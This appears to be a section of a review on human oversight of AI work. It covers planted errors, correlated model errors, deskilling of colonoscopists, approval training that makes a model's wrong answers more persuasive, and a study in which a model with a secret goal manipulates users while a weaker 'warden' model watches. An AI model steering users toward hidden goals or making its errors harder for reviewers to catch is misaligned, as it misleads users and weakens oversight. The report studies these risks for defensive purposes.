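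Citations could also help decide which answers to send to an expert. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. When most of them thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% for the other answers. By these figures, sending the unsupported fifth of the answers to an expert would have caught 13 of the AI's 24 errors, along with 25 correct answers. It would have missed the other 11 errors because most of the physicians thought a source supported them. Less-credentialed reviewers might learn to check whether a source supports a claim, although the raters here were physicians.

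### Planting errors in routine work

In the mammography experiment, the three groups of radiologists performed similarly when the AI's suggestions were right and differed only when they were wrong. This is good evidence that planting known errors in reviewers' normal work would reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary results. The other reason to plant errors is to keep reviewers alert, but the experiment did not test whether this works.

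A few planted errors can reveal a problem in a group of reviewers, but rating one person takes many more. If a reviewer catches 5 of 12, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 15% to 72%. If they catch 42 of 100, it runs from about 32% to 52%. An employer who planted one error in every 50 answers would need the reviewer to check 5,000 answers to reach that precision.

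How often the AI makes errors may matter too. Its suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms in one experiment and three of six diagnoses in the other. People who see that many mistakes might become suspicious. Reviewers working with a good AI might see hundreds of sound answers before the first bad one, so they could well do worse than the participants did.

### Answers that persuade

Training an AI on people's approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested this with people who had only a few minutes to check answers about stories and computer programs. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted more of its wrong answers.

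Explanations of the AI's advice can have a similar effect. Among 13 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations improved clinicians' performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Employers who ask for AI support that explains its reasoning may therefore make their reviewers more likely to accept its mistakes.

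One countermeasure is a second AI that monitors the conversation for manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 members of the public. Each participant discussed four decisions with an AI: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board and which files to let a coding assistant open. In two of the four, the AI had a secret goal, such as getting the participant to choose the weaker job candidate. For half the participants, a "warden" model read the conversation and could send private warnings, but it could not block messages or see the first AI's private reasoning.

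Participants made the decision that the manipulative AI promoted 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. Some participants would have made a poor choice without any manipulation, so persuasion doesn't account for all of the 65.4%, but the warden was assigned at random and the difference is large. The difference was smallest in the hiring decision, at 19 points, and was not statistically significant there.

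The warden also made people warier of honest advice. When the AI had no secret goal, participants made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often with the warden present. In the hiring conversations, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the participant. If manipulation were rare in a review, most of the warden's warnings could be false alarms.

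The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was an older and weaker model than the manipulative AI, Gemini 3 Flash. In simulations where other AI models played the users, wardens much weaker than the manipulator still cut its success rate by an average of 21 percentage points. This is encouraging for overseeing an AI that is more capable than the tools available to check it.

However, an AI instructed to manipulate differs from one whose training made its unintended mistakes sound convincing. The warden checks a conversation for signs of steering. A confident misdiagnosis in a neutral tone may show no such signs, and the warden would need medical knowledge to flag it.

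### When the second model makes the same mistake

If AI support shares the blind spots of the AI under review, far more flaws get through, as the calculation with 1,000 outputs illustrated. Using a different model for support is the obvious precaution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how different the available models are.

In a collection of answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

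Suppose a second model answers the same questions as the first, and a reviewer looks only at the answers on which they differ. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, the reviewer will never see 30% of the first model's errors. If the models chose their wrong answers at random, that share would be 17%.

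Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. When two models were both wrong, pairs from the same company gave the same answer more often than other pairs, by about two percentage points in the first collection and seven in the second, other things being equal. A different brand also doesn't guarantee a different model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

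More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Flawed test questions may explain part of this similarity. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got 160 questions wrong, and sometimes all or nearly all of them chose the same "wrong" answer because the question was flawed. A more accurate model makes fewer errors of its own, so flawed questions could account for a larger share of its total. But they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Kim and colleagues also found it when models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

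Taking a vote among many models does not eliminate wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which suggests that a reviewer could do better by accepting an answer only when all the models agree and escalating the rest. All 15 would agree on a wrong answer for at most 1.6% of the questions, so at least five sixths of the best model's errors would reach an expert. But the expert would also receive every question that only the weakest model got wrong. Using a few good models might be a better compromise, though it would let more errors through.

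Agreement between models cannot reveal errors they all share. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it sometimes marked their right answers wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of models against answers known to be correct.

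In professional work, that usually means having an expert judge a sample. The sample should be random so that it can include answers the AI was wrongly sure about. The expert should judge each case before seeing the AI's verdict, because wrong suggestions strongly influenced even very experienced radiologists. The grading results are good evidence that an AI can't replace such an audit, but they don't show how large the audit needs to be.

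### Skills without the AI

People who rely on AI support may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers. In late 2021, the centers introduced an AI that highlights suspicious growths, but they continued to do some colonoscopies without it.

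The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before doctors began using AI with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Zhou points out that it is unclear whether all of them were randomly assigned to a colonoscopy without AI. If doctors used the AI for the patients who worried them most, the unaided group would have been healthier. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and a quicker inspection finds fewer adenomas. However, the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection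 rate because men are more likely to have adenomas.

Two other studies found no lasting loss. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, and detection did not decline in the rooms without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before they used the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods, and the confidence interval still allows for a 24% fall in the odds of finding such a polyp.

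The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people work without AI again. In a published reply, Budzyń and Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both studies, called the Polish findings hypothesis-generating. The Polish situation is more relevant to employers, because reviewers will normally use AI support every day and may have no time to recover their skills if it fails.

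A loss of unaided skill could also make AI look more helpful in trials than it is. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, and doctors working without it found them in 36.7%. If the unaided doctors had become worse because they used AI with other patients, part of that eight-point difference would come from their lost skill. Zhou thinks this explanation is hard to support without knowing which of those doctors had used AI before.

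For reviewers who start with little training, the greater danger may be that they never acquire the skill. In Norway, the seven inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% after it was removed. But the patients were older by the last period, and after adjustment for such differences, the doctors did no better than at the start. The AI helped while they used it, but they apparently learned little from it. Some did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

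Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found a better result in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Doctors who had trained with AI later scored higher on quality measures than those trained conventionally. But the study used past records of only six doctors, so the ones who trained with AI may simply have been more talented. Neither study settles whether AI support could replace the practice that juniors lose when companies automate routine work.

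The usual proposal is to keep people in practice. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that people can reasonably practice a skill less when a tool does the job reliably, as long as they keep enough of the skill to notice when the tool fails. The proposal is sensible, but they cite no trial of it, and the Norwegian results support it only indirectly.

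If the eight-point benefit is real, doctors who turn the AI off to practice their skills would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 100 colonoscopies. Reviewers of AI work can avoid most of this harm by practicing on old answers that experts have already graded, where a missed error harms nobody and they can find out the same day what they overlooked.
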